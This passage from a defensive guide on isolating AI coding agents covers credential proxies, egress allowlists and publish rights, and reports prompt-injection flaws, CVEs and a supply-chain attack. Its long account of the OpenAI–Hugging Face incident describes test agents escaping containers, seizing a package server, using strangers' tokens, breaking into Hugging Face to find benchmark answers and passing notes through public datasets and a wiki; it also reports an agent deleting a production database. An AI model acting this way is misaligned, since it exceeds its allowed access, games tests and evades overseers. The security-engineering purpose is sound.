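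The harbour-dates run doesn't use any AWS service for its work, so it may not need a role. The role is optional on Lambda MicroVMs, another AWS product, but AWS says a machine without one cannot write its runtime logs to CloudWatch, the company's logging service. A role that can only write logs would be a sensible compromise there.

Sergio Garcia, a researcher at the security company BeyondTrust, used a Python package name to reach role credentials on AgentCore. *A Package Name Was All It Took to Reach an AI Agent's* (Smith, 2026) attributes this to `install_packages()`, a function in AWS's software kit for AgentCore that adds libraries to Code Interpreter, the service's sandbox for running code. The function checked each package name, placed it in an installation command and sent that to a shell. A shell treats some characters as instructions, so it could run a name containing them as a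 command.

The first check rejected five such characters but not the newline, which also starts a new command. In April 2026, AWS replaced it with a pattern that names had to match. Garcia got past that too, because the pattern accepted almost anything inside the square brackets that Python's installer uses for optional extras. The original flaw is CVE-2026-12530, and this second one is CVE-2026-16796. In July, version 1.18.1 tightened the pattern and quoted every name so that the shell reads it as text. Quoting protects against shell commands more reliably than a pattern does because it doesn't require predicting what a hostile name will look like.

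AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) puts more weight on names that the installer itself reads as options. One option could direct the installer to an attacker's package server, and another could expose files in the sandbox. Quoting the names would not have prevented this, because the installer still reads a quoted option as an option, so the function also needs to check names against a strict pattern.

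According to Infosecurity Magazine, credentials could be stolen this way only if an attacker could influence the package name, the application used a vulnerable version, and the customer had attached a role to a custom Code Interpreter. The name could come from a user, a web page the agent had read, or a dependency list in someone else's repository. The attack did not break the Firecracker isolation. AWS scored both flaws at 7.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of CVSS, the usual severity scale, and 8.4 under version 4.0. BeyondTrust warned that an attacker's use of the role could look like normal application activity in AWS's logs.

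Customers should upgrade to 1.18.1 or later. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) advises those who can't upgrade not to pass untrusted or model-generated names to the function. But an agent that writes and runs its own code in Code Interpreter could already reach the endpoint without either flaw, and so could any hostile package it installed. The fixes matter most to applications that let outsiders choose a package but not run code, while other applications still depend on the role's permissions for protection.

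### Secrets present only during setup

Many runs need a secret only to prepare the container. Suppose harbour-dates tests against a private library that requires a token to download. The job can supply the token to a setup script, remove it when the download finishes and only then start the agent. The agent then has no token to reveal when it reads the doctored bug report.

This does not protect the token from the packages themselves, because npm packages can include scripts that run during installation, while the token is still present. A safer job downloads the packages with scripts turned off, removes the token, and then runs the scripts the project needs. This takes one extra command, and a few packages don't work properly when their scripts run late.

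The clean-up has to remove other copies of the token as well as the environment variable. The installer may have written the token to its settings file, and Git stores the address it downloaded from, including any token in that address. A background process started by a package keeps its own copy in memory. If the platform saves a snapshot after setup, every run restored from it can inherit these copies.

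Docker's sandboxes enforce the change of phase in the proxy. A kit (a packaged agent configuration) can declare a credential for the installation phase, and Docker stops adding it to requests before the agent starts. However, if any credential for the later phase uses the same domain, the proxy keeps adding credentials to requests for that domain, even when the two credentials have different service names. So a kit that needs GitHub in both phases keeps its access to GitHub after setup ends.

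Publishing comes at the end of the harbour-dates run, so this method can't supply the npm token to the agent. The company could instead start a separate publishing job after the agent finishes, which is also how trusted publishing usually works.

### A GitHub request through a credential proxy

A credential proxy keeps the real credential outside the sandbox for the whole run. Docker's proxy runs on the developer's own machine, and Docker handles its cloud sandboxes separately, but the steps are much the same in any proxy of this type. In this example, the harbour-dates agent uses GitHub's command-line program to propose its repair.

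When the program reads its token from the environment, it gets the placeholder `proxy-managed`. It can't distinguish this from a real token, so it builds a normal request to `api.github.com` and puts the placeholder in the authorization header, which GitHub uses to identify the caller.

The request goes to the proxy, which compares its destination with a list of domains. For the GitHub service, Docker lists six domains, including `api.github.com` and `github.com`. The list doesn't include GitHub's package registry, so users have to set up a separate secret to install private packages from there. The network policy also has to allow the connection.

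At this point the proxy has the request's destination but can't read the header, because HTTPS encrypts the request with a protocol called TLS. This kind of proxy therefore ends the encrypted connection itself. It presents a certificate for `api.github.com` signed with its own key, and the program accepts the certificate because the sandbox's list of trusted certificate issuers includes the proxy. Node.js, which runs npm, normally uses its own built-in list, so npm may reject the connection until someone adds the proxy's certificate to that list too.

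The proxy then opens a second encrypted connection, checks that the real GitHub is at the other end and replaces the header:

```text
Sandbox to proxy:  Authorization: Bearer proxy-managed
Proxy to GitHub:   Authorization: Bearer <real token>
```

GitHub receives a valid request and creates the proposal. It sends its response to the proxy over the second connection, and the proxy forwards it to the program over the first. The program reports success, and any log inside the sandbox shows only the placeholder.

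Docker normally keeps the real token in the host operating system's keychain. On Linux servers without a keychain, it uses a file, and any process that can read the file can take the token. A company can also have the proxy fetch the token from a password manager or a helper program when it is needed. The proxy then keeps the token for 55 minutes by default. Docker tells users to store any helper program outside the folders that the sandbox can write to, because otherwise the agent could edit a program that runs on the host.

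Some agents sign in with an account instead of a key. Codex asks the user to sign in on the host, while Claude Code, Cursor and Droid ask inside the sandbox. Docker says the sign-in still runs on the host and the token never enters the sandbox. However, a kit's author can turn this protection off with a setting called `passthrough`, which sends the real token into the sandbox. Anyone reviewing a kit should search for that setting.

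During an unattended run, if nobody has approved a kit's request for a credential, Docker starts the sandbox without it and at most prints a warning. An agent that has to publish a release may then discover halfway through that its token doesn't work, and start looking for another. The operator should approve the credential in advance and set the job to stop if it is missing.

### Where a proxy falls short

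Replacing a header works only when the secret is in a header. Many AWS services instead expect a signed request. The client uses its secret key to calculate a signature for the request and sends the signature, not the key. If the client has only a placeholder, the signature is wrong and the proxy has nothing to replace. The proxy could sign the request again with the real key, but it would have to implement AWS's signing rules.

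SSH, which developers use to log in to servers and often to send code to GitHub, doesn't have HTTP headers either. Docker handles it by forwarding the host's SSH agent, a program that holds private keys and signs with them on request. A process in the sandbox can request a signature but can't copy the key. A hijacked test library could still use those signatures to log in as the developer to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows. Forwarding is on by default, although kits in Docker's newest format have to request it. The harbour-dates run can reach GitHub over HTTPS, so the company should turn forwarding off.

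Databases usually have their own login protocols, and some require the client to answer a challenge with a value computed from the password. A proxy can handle the login only if it supports that database's protocol. A company without such a proxy can give the run a short-lived database account with few rights and accept that code in the sandbox can read the account's password.

Some services expect the key in the web address or the body of the request. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* described a proxy that worked with these services because it replaced the placeholder for a custom secret anywhere in a request. In the current version, the proxy replaces it only in headers that the user has chosen or that the settings list. This is less convenient but safer, because under the old rule a program could have put the placeholder in a public comment, and the proxy would have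 filled in the real key before the service published it. If a service accepts keys only in the address, a tool server outside the sandbox is a better solution, particularly because web servers often log the addresses they receive.

A service can also send the key back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. When Docker's proxy has inserted a custom secret, it searches the response for that secret, including versions in three common encodings, and masks any it finds. Docker acknowledges that this can't guarantee secrecy. The proxy doesn't inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way traffic, and it won't detect a secret that a service has split across several fields. Masking can also damage a response so that the program can't read it.

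A proxy also leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, so an agent whose GitHub token can delete branches can still delete them. Every other program in the sandbox can too, because the proxy chooses the credential by the request's destination, not by which program sent it. A hijacked test library could send its own request to GitHub, and the proxy would add the token. The library couldn't copy the token and use it later, which is a real improvement, but it could still do damage that takes only one request.

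A proxy is therefore a poor way to supply the npm token to the sandbox that runs the tests. The library could simply send npm a release, and the proxy would authenticate it. A publishing server in its own container, as in the compromise at the end of the last section, can at least check what it receives before using the token.

### Approved destinations that nobody checked

A proxy must also send the secret to the right place. Peyton Kennedy, a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, found that Docker Sandboxes did not ensure this for third-party kits. He published the flaw in Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* on 30 November 2026, the day Docker released the fix.

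The kit specifies which domains should receive a credential from the proxy. From version 0.43.0, released in September, Docker asked the developer to approve those domains and saved them. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026), the proxy never read the saved domains again. It checked only that the developer had approved something for that service, then sent the real key to whatever domains the current version of the kit listed.

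Kennedy approved a kit that listed Anthropic's address as its only destination, then replaced it with a version that listed a test server on his own machine. The next sandbox started without an approval prompt, and the proxy sent a dummy key to the server unencrypted. The approval remained in effect after he deleted the sandbox. An earlier version of Docker's documentation told users that Docker would prompt them again if a kit requested new domains, so a user who had read it carefully would still have been exposed.

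According to Docker's description in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), an attack required the developer to have approved the service earlier and to start the altered kit later. The attacker didn't need access to the developer's computer. A kit could also add its own server to the sandbox's network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist wouldn't have blocked the theft. Afterwards, the log showed an allowed connection but didn't record that the proxy had added a key.

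Kennedy and Docker disagree about the flaw's severity. Under CVSS 4.0, Kennedy scores it 6.9 and Docker scores it 5.6, both medium. Kennedy also scores it 8.2, or high, under version 3.1. He lowered that from 9.3 because the attack begins with a file that the developer downloads. According to The Hacker News, the version 4.0 scores differ because Kennedy counts harm to the account behind a stolen key and Docker doesn't. Kennedy's view is more useful for a company deciding how quickly to act, because the account is what the attacker wants.

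Version 0.55.0 enforces the approved destinations for both API keys and sign-in tokens, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. The article also advises developers to review their third-party kits, replace any keys that may have leaked and check their bills and repositories for unexpected use. Thirteen services shared the affected code, though Kennedy tested only Anthropic's. Nobody has reported an attack or established whether Docker's cloud sandboxes had the same fault.

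Docker's defaults increased the possible damage. A secret that a user stores for a service is available to every sandbox on the machine unless the user limits it to one, so a single altered kit could have taken a key shared by all the developer's projects. A company with such a proxy should store a separate key for each project. It should also test the proxy by changing an approved destination and confirming that the proxy doesn't send the key to the new one.

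### When the agent's own software steals credentials

On 17 November 2026, an attacker published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* combines findings from the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. OX counted about 190,000 downloads of the package a month.

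The releases installed a file that Python runs every time it starts, so the theft didn't depend on anyone using the toolkit. They also kept the genuine core of the framework, and agents built with it still worked normally. PyPI quarantined the first release, but the attacker still uploaded the second. None of the three companies has explained how the attacker got the right to publish.

The code targeted most of the places where the methods above leave credentials. It collected environment variables whose names contained words such as "TOKEN" or "SECRET" and read the environments of up to 300 other processes. It copied `.env` files and the saved logins of npm, Git, Docker and other tools. It then tried to obtain new credentials from cloud services, including tokens for the machine's identity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The second release also tried to obtain the identity tokens that GitHub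 issues to build jobs, which trusted publishing relies on. Help Net Security reports StepSecurity's caution that nobody has confirmed that any service issued a token in response.

Eric Paulsen of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that companies should treat a build system as a credential if it can request new tokens. Replacing every stored password after an attack is not enough, because the attacker may not need any of them. StepSecurity adds that replacing stored secrets doesn't cancel identity tokens that a service has already issued. It advises teams to isolate affected machines before running Python on them again, rebuild them from a clean base and stay on version 1.26.0. It also recommends reviewing which cloud roles and identities those machines could use.

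A credential proxy would have helped if the framework had been running inside the sandbox, because the thief would have found placeholders instead of real credentials. But many companies run the harness outside the sandbox, next to the real credentials, because they trust it more than the project's code. If the harbour-dates harness had been built with agent-framework, the malicious release would have run there too, and isolating the tests with gVisor or a microVM would not have helped. The harness needs the same precautions as the project, such as fixed dependency versions and a delay before adopting new releases.

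Paulsen recommends installing dependencies from an internal collection of approved versions, deleting build environments after each job, using credentials that expire within an hour, and blocking connections to unapproved destinations. Expiry limits how long a stolen token works but does not prevent theft during the run, since the malicious code sent everything in a single request.

### Supplying the four harbour-dates credentials

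With the harness outside the sandbox, the model key can stay in the harness. The tests never call the model, so they don't need a placeholder key. The company should use a key that belongs only to this project and has a spending limit, because a compromised harness could still read it.

A proxy is a good way to supply the GitHub token, because the agent uses the token throughout the run with ordinary tools that send it in a header, and the company can limit it to the harbour-dates repository. The proxy should add the token only to requests for the GitHub domains that the job uses. The tests can still use the token while they run, so if the company releases whatever reaches the main branch, the token shouldn't have permission to change that branch.

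The npm token belongs in the publishing server's container. A mounted file is adequate if the server runs none of the project's code. The company can replace the file without restarting the server. The hosting token could go in the same container to save work, but a flaw in the publishing server would then expose both the package and the site. If the company hosted the documentation in an AWS storage bucket, a separate upload server could use a role that can write only to that bucket, and the company would have no long-lived hosting token to store.

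## Restricting where the container can connect

A program that has read a token still has to send it out of the sandbox. The pod specification for harbour-dates leaves the network open, so a hijacked test library could send the company's files to any server on the internet. An egress allowlist closes most of these routes by blocking connections to every outside destination that isn't on the list.

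### A policy for harbour-dates

The company should start by blocking all connections. Podala Narasimha does this in both directions for every part of the cluster where agents or sandboxes run, then adds exceptions. The block has to be enforced from outside the sandbox, because many tools read a proxy's address from an environment variable, which a hostile program can ignore and connect directly. Kubernetes accepts network policies even on clusters whose network software doesn't enforce them, so someone should check that a forbidden connection fails.

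Name lookups also need restricting, because they can carry data out of the sandbox. Programs refer to services by name and must look up the address to connect to. An ordinary resolver, the server that answers these lookups, forwards any it can't answer to the server responsible for that domain. If an attacker owns the domain, hostile code can put part of a token in the name it looks up, and the attacker receives it without the sandbox ever connecting to the attacker's server. In September 2026, as Ghosh recounts, OpenAI reported that an agent in a training sandbox had reached an outside chatbot through name lookups, which the network filter didn't cover.

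A controlled resolver answers only for names on the allowlist and never forwards other queries. Ghosh's design removes lookups from the sandbox. His virtual machine has no network card, only a channel to a proxy on the host, and the proxy looks up each name. The proxy refuses any address that belongs to a private network, the host or a cloud metadata endpoint, even if the name is on the allowlist. It then connects to the address it checked, because a domain's owner could otherwise return one address for the check and another for the connection. These checks protect the metadata endpoint only where requests have to pass through the proxy, and on AgentCore they don't have to.

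The second exception is the model endpoint. If the harness runs outside the sandbox, only the harness needs access to it. If the agent runs inside, the proxy should put the company's own key on every model request. Otherwise, hostile code could call the same endpoint with an attacker's key and send stolen text to the attacker's account.

The sandbox should install dependencies from a package mirror, an internal server that downloads packages from npm and keeps copies, because a mirror can refuse every request except downloads. Ghosh's ready-made npm rule instead permits the public registry by name. That is simpler, but it also lets publishing requests through, because npm publishes a package by sending a PUT request to the same host that serves installations.

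The code host is the last exception, and needs rules of its own. The whole policy then looks like this:

| Component | May contact | For what |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Model endpoint | Model requests |
| Command sandbox | Package mirror | Downloads |
| Command sandbox | GitHub, through the credential proxy | Work on the harbour-dates repository |
| Package mirror | npm registry | Downloads |
| Publishing server | npm registry | Releases of harbour-dates |
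| Documentation server | Hosting company | Uploads to one site |

The tool servers need limits as much as the sandbox does, because they hold credentials and run other people's software.

The proxy should log every refusal with the run, the host, the port and the reason. Tests for a date-formatting package don't need to contact an unknown domain, so even one such entry is worth investigating. Ghosh's proxy records up to 20 refusals a second for each sandbox and only counts the rest, which stops a program in a loop from filling the log. Any log that includes full web addresses needs careful handling, because some addresses contain keys.

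### Rules by address, name and request

A standard Kubernetes network policy identifies outside destinations by IP address. Podala Narasimha considers this insufficient for services that programs contact by name, because their addresses change. When an address changes, a rule that used to work can break the build, and the old address may now belong to someone else. Large content delivery networks also put many customers' sites behind the same addresses, so a rule that permits one site can permit thousands of others.

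Some network software, including Cilium for Kubernetes, accepts domain names in its rules. It can monitor DNS lookups and permit the addresses they return. The rules then keep working when a domain's addresses change, but they also permit connections to any other domain that shares those addresses.

An HTTPS connection normally begins with a message that contains the server's name in readable form, so a proxy can check the name itself. Ghosh's proxy requires this name to match the host that the program requested, and it refuses connections that encrypt the name. A proxy that doesn't decrypt the traffic can't read the request that follows. Hostile code could therefore name a permitted site in the opening message and a different site in the encrypted request, and a content delivery network that serves both might pass the request to the second site.

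To enforce rules by path and method, the proxy has to decrypt and read the request, as a credential proxy does when it adds a token. It can then allow downloads but not uploads, or access to one project but not another.

A rule that allows only GET requests can block some legitimate reads and still let data out. Web developers use GET to read and POST or PUT to change something, but Git uses POST when it fetches code over HTTPS, so the rule would break an ordinary clone. A GET request can carry data out because the program chooses the address and can write a message into it. The agents in the July 2026 incident below passed notes to one another in folder names.

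### Allowed destinations that lead further

The most obvious problem is a permitted host that accepts uploads. Suppose the policy permits GitHub's main site and its API, as Ghosh's GitHub preset does. The company's token can reach only the harbour-dates repository, but the doctored bug report could supply a token for the attacker's own account. GitHub would accept an upload with that token, and the proxy could detect only a connection to a permitted host. The agent could also find a token that a stranger published by mistake. Permitting the whole host therefore permits uploads to any account for which the sandbox contains a credential.

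The credential proxy can prevent this by discarding any authorization header from the sandbox and inserting the company's own. Replacing only a known placeholder is not enough, because an attacker's real token would pass through unchanged. Rules by repository and method then narrow the company's token further:

| Request to GitHub | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch harbour-dates | Allow | The run needs the code |
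| Push to harbour-dates | Allow | The run saves its repair there |
| Open a proposal for harbour-dates through the REST API | Allow | A maintainer reviews the repair |
| Use the GraphQL API | Block | Reads and writes share one path |
| Create a repository or a gist (a shared snippet) | Block | The task doesn't need either |
| Contact any other repository | Block | Dependencies come from the mirror |

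Blocking GraphQL breaks many commands in GitHub's command-line program, including the one that opens pull requests, but the agent can call the REST API instead. The path also doesn't show the proxy which branch a push will change, since Git puts that in the body, so GitHub itself has to protect the main branch. Because harbour-dates is a public project, anyone can read what the agent pushes. The rules don't prevent leaks into the company's own repository, but they do confine leaks to that repository, where the maintainers can find and delete them.

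Some services, such as translation sites, link previewers and screenshot tools, fetch web addresses on request, so a sandbox that can contact one of them can reach other sites through it. Ghosh warns that even the Go language's official module proxy, which many build jobs need, can relay data this way. A host-level rule can't distinguish proper use of such a service from misuse, so the operator has to leave the service off the allowlist or restrict the addresses it will fetch.

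An allowed destination can also have a flaw that lets an agent take it over and gain its network access. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) points out that people usually judge each allowlist entry by the data that could leave through it. They should also ask what the service itself can reach. A package mirror, for example, needs an internet connection to do its job.

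### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents worked in containers without direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the containers could reach Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted and that could connect to the internet to fetch packages. Some other research jobs could read web pages through a cache.

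The trouble began in May, during training, when agents found that they could write files to the Artifactory package server with a shared credential OpenAI had given the jobs. One agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it. Others found such notes and replied, so separate runs could share what they learned. The agents could do this without exploiting a software flaw because the server accepted writes. By 26 May, agents were also reaching the internet through a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets a caller make a server fetch an address the caller chooses.

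On the same day, agents in an unrelated job found six access tokens that users of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, had exposed in public. The agents sent write requests through the permitted web cache, created a repository and set up a small web proxy on the site. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July intrusion, but it shows that a "web reading" permission does little to restrict agents if the route also carries writes and credentials.

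In late June, agents obtained administrator rights over the package server, Artifactory, through a flaw in how it renewed tokens. A monitoring alert on 27 June led responders to the activity, and they decided the test could continue. Artifactory failed under the load on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new jobs, blocked the vulnerable paths and resumed the tests on 7 July. The rebuild repaired the known flaws, but Artifactory still had a route to the whole internet, and by the next day the agents had internet access again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

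The agents were looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents took over a test application that a customer of Modal, a cloud provider, had left open without a login, and used it as a base. They guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions.

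Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the break-in to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's processing system. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 production workers. They gained full control of at least one machine, administrator-level access to a connected cluster, and copies of four private code repositories. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models or published packages. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. According to that timeline, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names suggested a link to the test.

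The agents used public repositories as storage throughout. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face tokens with write access in a public dataset and shared them with the others. The agents then placed commands in another public dataset. A script on the compromised workers fetched the commands every five seconds and uploaded the results to the same dataset. In one case, agents encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and stored the parts in a public dataset. An egress allowlist on those workers would probably not have stopped this traffic, because a machine that processes Hugging Face datasets needs access to Hugging Face.

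Public storage also exposed the stolen material to anyone else. HiddenLayer, a security company, found the agents' tools and stolen data in repositories that needed no login. According to SC Media, HiddenLayer's analysis lists 544 objects that the agents uploaded to two of these repositories over about eight and a half hours. The objects included a cloud credential that was still valid when the agents uploaded it.

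*OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark*, a second-hand account by Crosley, reports that a network allowlist kept the agents out of Hugging Face's production database.

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research container service, moved every job there into a microVM and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Its new design has independent network controls at the sandbox and around the cluster, and is meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own limits. High-risk jobs may use only a cached internet service. JFrog released fixes, and its release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026). The chatbot incident that Ghosh cites came to light weeks after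 OpenAI published this plan, which suggests that finding every route is hard.

Agents had been probing Artifactory for at least two months before the escape, and OpenAI trained the main model during that period. GitLab, writing before OpenAI's full report, put the escape within the first hour of the test, which makes it sound quicker than it was. Most attackers of a date-formatting package will have far fewer resources, but GitLab's advice is still easy enough for a small company to follow: block the mirror's administrative routes, let the mirror contact only the registries it serves, and watch for long connections or bulk uploads. Restricting the mirror to those registries would have helped most against the request forgery flaw, because the agents could not have made Artifactory contact anything else. A firewall outside the mirror has to enforce this restriction, or an agent that controls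 the mirror can remove it.

The harbour-dates mirror, like a shared package cache, should refuse all writes from the sandbox. Even then, a flaw in the mirror can let one run replace what another installs. OpenAI found that agents had replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with their own, though it found no evidence that any job ran the altered image.

Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that the agents didn't need access to a caching proxy. OpenAI said some jobs needed to install packages. On most days, Keirstead's view holds for harbour-dates, because the company can put the dependencies in the container image and run the tests without a mirror. It can then allow access to the mirror only for runs that change a dependency.

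### What the restrictions cost

The first strict policy usually breaks the build. Some npm packages download a compiled program from another site when they install, and blocking that download may cause a missing-file error rather than a network error. GitHub uses several hosts, so Ghosh's preset needs separate entries for the website, the API, source archives, raw files, releases and large files. After an installation, npm also sends the registry a list of the project's dependencies to check for known vulnerabilities. A mirror that permits only downloads will refuse this POST request, so the company has to run the check elsewhere.

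Maintainers can find most of the entries missing from the allowlist by building a trusted version of the project and checking which connections are refused. They shouldn't build the list from a run that reads strangers' bug reports, because an attacker could use a report to get a destination added. They should also remove hosts the project no longer uses. The container can still connect to those hosts, and the leftover entries are easy to miss because they don't cause errors.

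Ghosh's system holds a connection to an unlisted host for up to two minutes while a person on the host machine decides whether to allow it. This suits a developer at a desk, but overnight nobody answers and the run loses the connection. A person who sees 20 such requests an hour will also start approving them without reading. For unattended runs, it is better to refuse unlisted connections immediately and let a maintainer change the list in the morning.

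When policy blocks a connection, the harness should tell the agent so plainly and let the run end with the task unfinished. In May, an OpenAI agent couldn't open the Google Drive links its task depended on, so it attacked Artifactory to try to reach them. OpenAI also found that agents used the message board more often when they were allowed more reasoning, and that unsolved tasks led to much of their probing. These were unusual models on unusually hard tests, but any agent that treats a refusal as a fault to work around will spend its time looking for gaps in the policy.

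### Splitting a task that needs the open web

Some tasks don't fit an allowlist because nobody can list the sites they need in advance. To fix the leap-year bug, for example, the agent may need to read the report, look up the calendar rules and see how other libraries handle them. Podala Narasimha advises against combining untrusted input, sensitive access and outside communication in one session unless a person approves it. The company can do most of this by splitting the work into two runs.

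| | Research run | Repair run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Open web, reading only | Package mirror and the harbour-dates repository |
| Credentials available to its sandbox | None | GitHub token, through the proxy |
| Reads | Bug report and web pages | Source code and the research result |
| Produces | A short result in a fixed format | A proposed change |

If a web page hijacks the research run, the attacker finds no token to steal. The run shouldn't contain private source code either, because open web access would let it send that code anywhere. This doesn't matter for harbour-dates, whose code is public, but a company with a closed product should supply only the few lines the question is about.

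If the research run writes a page of notes, the notes can carry an injected instruction to the repair run, which has the token. For this bug, the research run could instead return a list of years, each marked as a leap year or not. A small program can reject anything that isn't a year and a yes or no, so an instruction can't get through. When a task needs prose, as many do, a person should read it before the second run starts. The repair run also must not read the original bug report, so the proxy should block the path to the repository's issues.

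The repair run still installs other people's packages and can push code. Removing web access makes theft harder but doesn't prevent a harmful change, so the run must not be able to connect to the publishing server until someone has approved the repair.

The research run can harm other people's sites, even without the company's credentials. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that were supposed to read the web but not write to it. Starting in May, they used a small German programming wiki as a message board, and they kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it.

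The research run should fetch pages through a separate service that sends only GET requests and removes cookies and authorization headers. That would block the kind of write request that agents sent to Hugging Face with strangers' tokens. It can't guarantee that the run only reads, because some older websites change a page in response to a GET request. Reading pages that the company saved beforehand is safer, since it sends nothing to the outside site, but it doesn't help with a question that nobody expected.

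Two runs take longer than one, particularly if the repair raises a new question, because the repair run should then stop and leave a request for another research run. Giving the repair run web access partway through would be quicker, but the same sandbox would then have both the GitHub token and a way to send data anywhere.

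## Working out what an agent with publish or deploy rights can change

The network policy for harbour-dates deliberately leaves one route open, from the publishing server to npm, and npm will act on any valid request sent along it. The possible damage depends on what the credentials permit and on what other people's computers do with the result, two things companies often learn only after an accident.

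### Listing what a run can reach

For a project the size of harbour-dates, a maintainer can list by hand what the agent can actually change. The list should start with every credential the run can use, wherever it is stored, including tokens that a proxy adds to requests, tokens inside tool servers, any role available from a metadata endpoint and any old keys in files the agent can read.

For each credential, the maintainer lists every operation that the service will accept with it. A token's intended purpose is a poor guide to what it allows. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS deleted the production database with a token that the founder had made for managing domain names. If the service's documentation is vague, the token is worth testing on a throwaway project.

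Each operation can also set off automatic processes. Merging code may start a build, for example, and writing to a shared cache may change what another job installs that night. These processes usually have credentials of their own. If the agent can change the code that a process runs, that process's credentials belong on the list too, and the maintainer has to repeat the exercise for them. In symbols, let C₀ be the credentials the run starts with, and let K(C) be the credentials of every process whose code someone holding C can change. Then

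Cₙ₊₁ = Cₙ ∪ K(Cₙ),

and the list is complete when a round adds nothing new. A process that runs fixed code on the agent's input is less serious. The maintainer can record what it does with that input and leave its credentials off.

The list should also say who can undo each operation, because the answer can differ between a website's buttons and its API. For harbour-dates it might look like this, if the agent may merge its own repairs:

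| What the run can use | What it permits | What follows automatically | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model key | Model requests | Charges to the company | Nobody, though a spending limit caps the loss |
| GitHub token | Pushing branches, opening and merging proposals | Tests after each push, a release after each merge | Maintainers can restore the code but can't recall the release |
| npm token | Publishing any version of harbour-dates | Other projects install it | The company can withdraw it from npm but not from other machines |
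| Hosting token | Replacing any file on the site | Visitors' browsers run the new scripts | The company, if it has kept a copy |
| Package cache, if the sandbox can write to it | Replacing a stored package | Later jobs install the replacement | Maintainers, once they notice |
| Accounts that anyone can open | Whatever the service allows a new user | Depends on the service | The service's staff |

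People tend to forget the last row because the company never issued those credentials. The row also includes tokens that strangers have exposed publicly, such as the ones OpenAI's agents used in the Hugging Face incident. A strict egress allowlist can leave the row empty.

For a public package, the formula also applies outside the company. Whoever can publish harbour-dates can run code in the build jobs of every project that installs it, and those jobs have tokens too. A maintainer can't list them all, so it is practical to list only the company's own systems and write "anyone who installs this" beside the npm token.

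### When merging amounts to publishing

Suppose the company takes the npm token away from the run altogether. The agent may still merge a repair once the tests pass, and the repository contains this release workflow:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
  id-token: write
jobs:
  release:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@v4
      - uses: actions/setup-node@v4
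        with: {node-version: 24, registry-url: "https://registry.npmjs.org"}
      - run: npm ci
      - run: npm test
      - run: npm publish
```

A merge changes the main branch, so GitHub starts the job. The job downloads the merged code, installs the dependencies, runs the tests and publishes. It has no stored npm token because the company uses trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived identity token from a named build workflow. The `id-token` line lets the job request this token. npm confirms that the token comes from the right workflow. The agent has released a new version of harbour-dates without having an npm credential.

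npm would reject the release if its version number were already in use. But the number is in `package.json`, which the agent can edit like any other file.

GitHub grants the `id-token` permission to the whole job, so the tests in that job can also request the publishing identity. The hijacked test library described earlier would then run on a machine outside the sandbox with the ability to publish, even if the agent had merged a correct fix.

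Taking away the right to merge may not be enough either. When someone pushes a branch, GitHub generally uses the copy of the workflow on that branch. An agent that can edit workflow files could push a side branch with a workflow that runs on every push, and npm would accept the release because the repository and file name match, unless the company had set a further condition. Other companies have a bot that merges any pull request that passes its tests, or a job that publishes whenever someone adds a version tag. In all these setups, a permission that GitHub lists under "contents" can let an agent deploy.

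Hosting services have the same kind of link. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* describes restricted environments on Railway, a cloud provider. Team members without administrator rights can't see these environments' settings or logs, but they can still deploy to them by pushing code. An agent with a member's access would be able to do the same, and a maintainer who checked only the hosting permissions could easily miss this.

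The connection can be indirect, as it was in a release at Cline, an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub job in which Claude, Anthropic's model, read and answered new issues. *Post-mortem*, the company's own account (Rizwan, 2026), says the job could read the repository and write to issues but couldn't push code. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the job by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. A reviewer who checked only the job's GitHub permissions would probably have approved it.

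The issue job also shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had the tokens for publishing Cline to npm and two editor extension stores. An attacker who took over the issue job through prompt injection could leave altered files in the cache, and the release job would load them that night. Adnan Khan, who found the flaw, explains in *Clinejection* (2026) that jobs on the main branch can use this cache even if it isn't in their configuration.

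The nightly tokens could also publish production releases, because both extension stores tie a token to the publisher rather than to a single extension, and on npm the nightly and production versions of Cline's command-line program were the same package. Cline told Khan that its production release process required a maintainer's approval. This gave limited protection, because someone who has copied a token can publish from their own computer without that approval.

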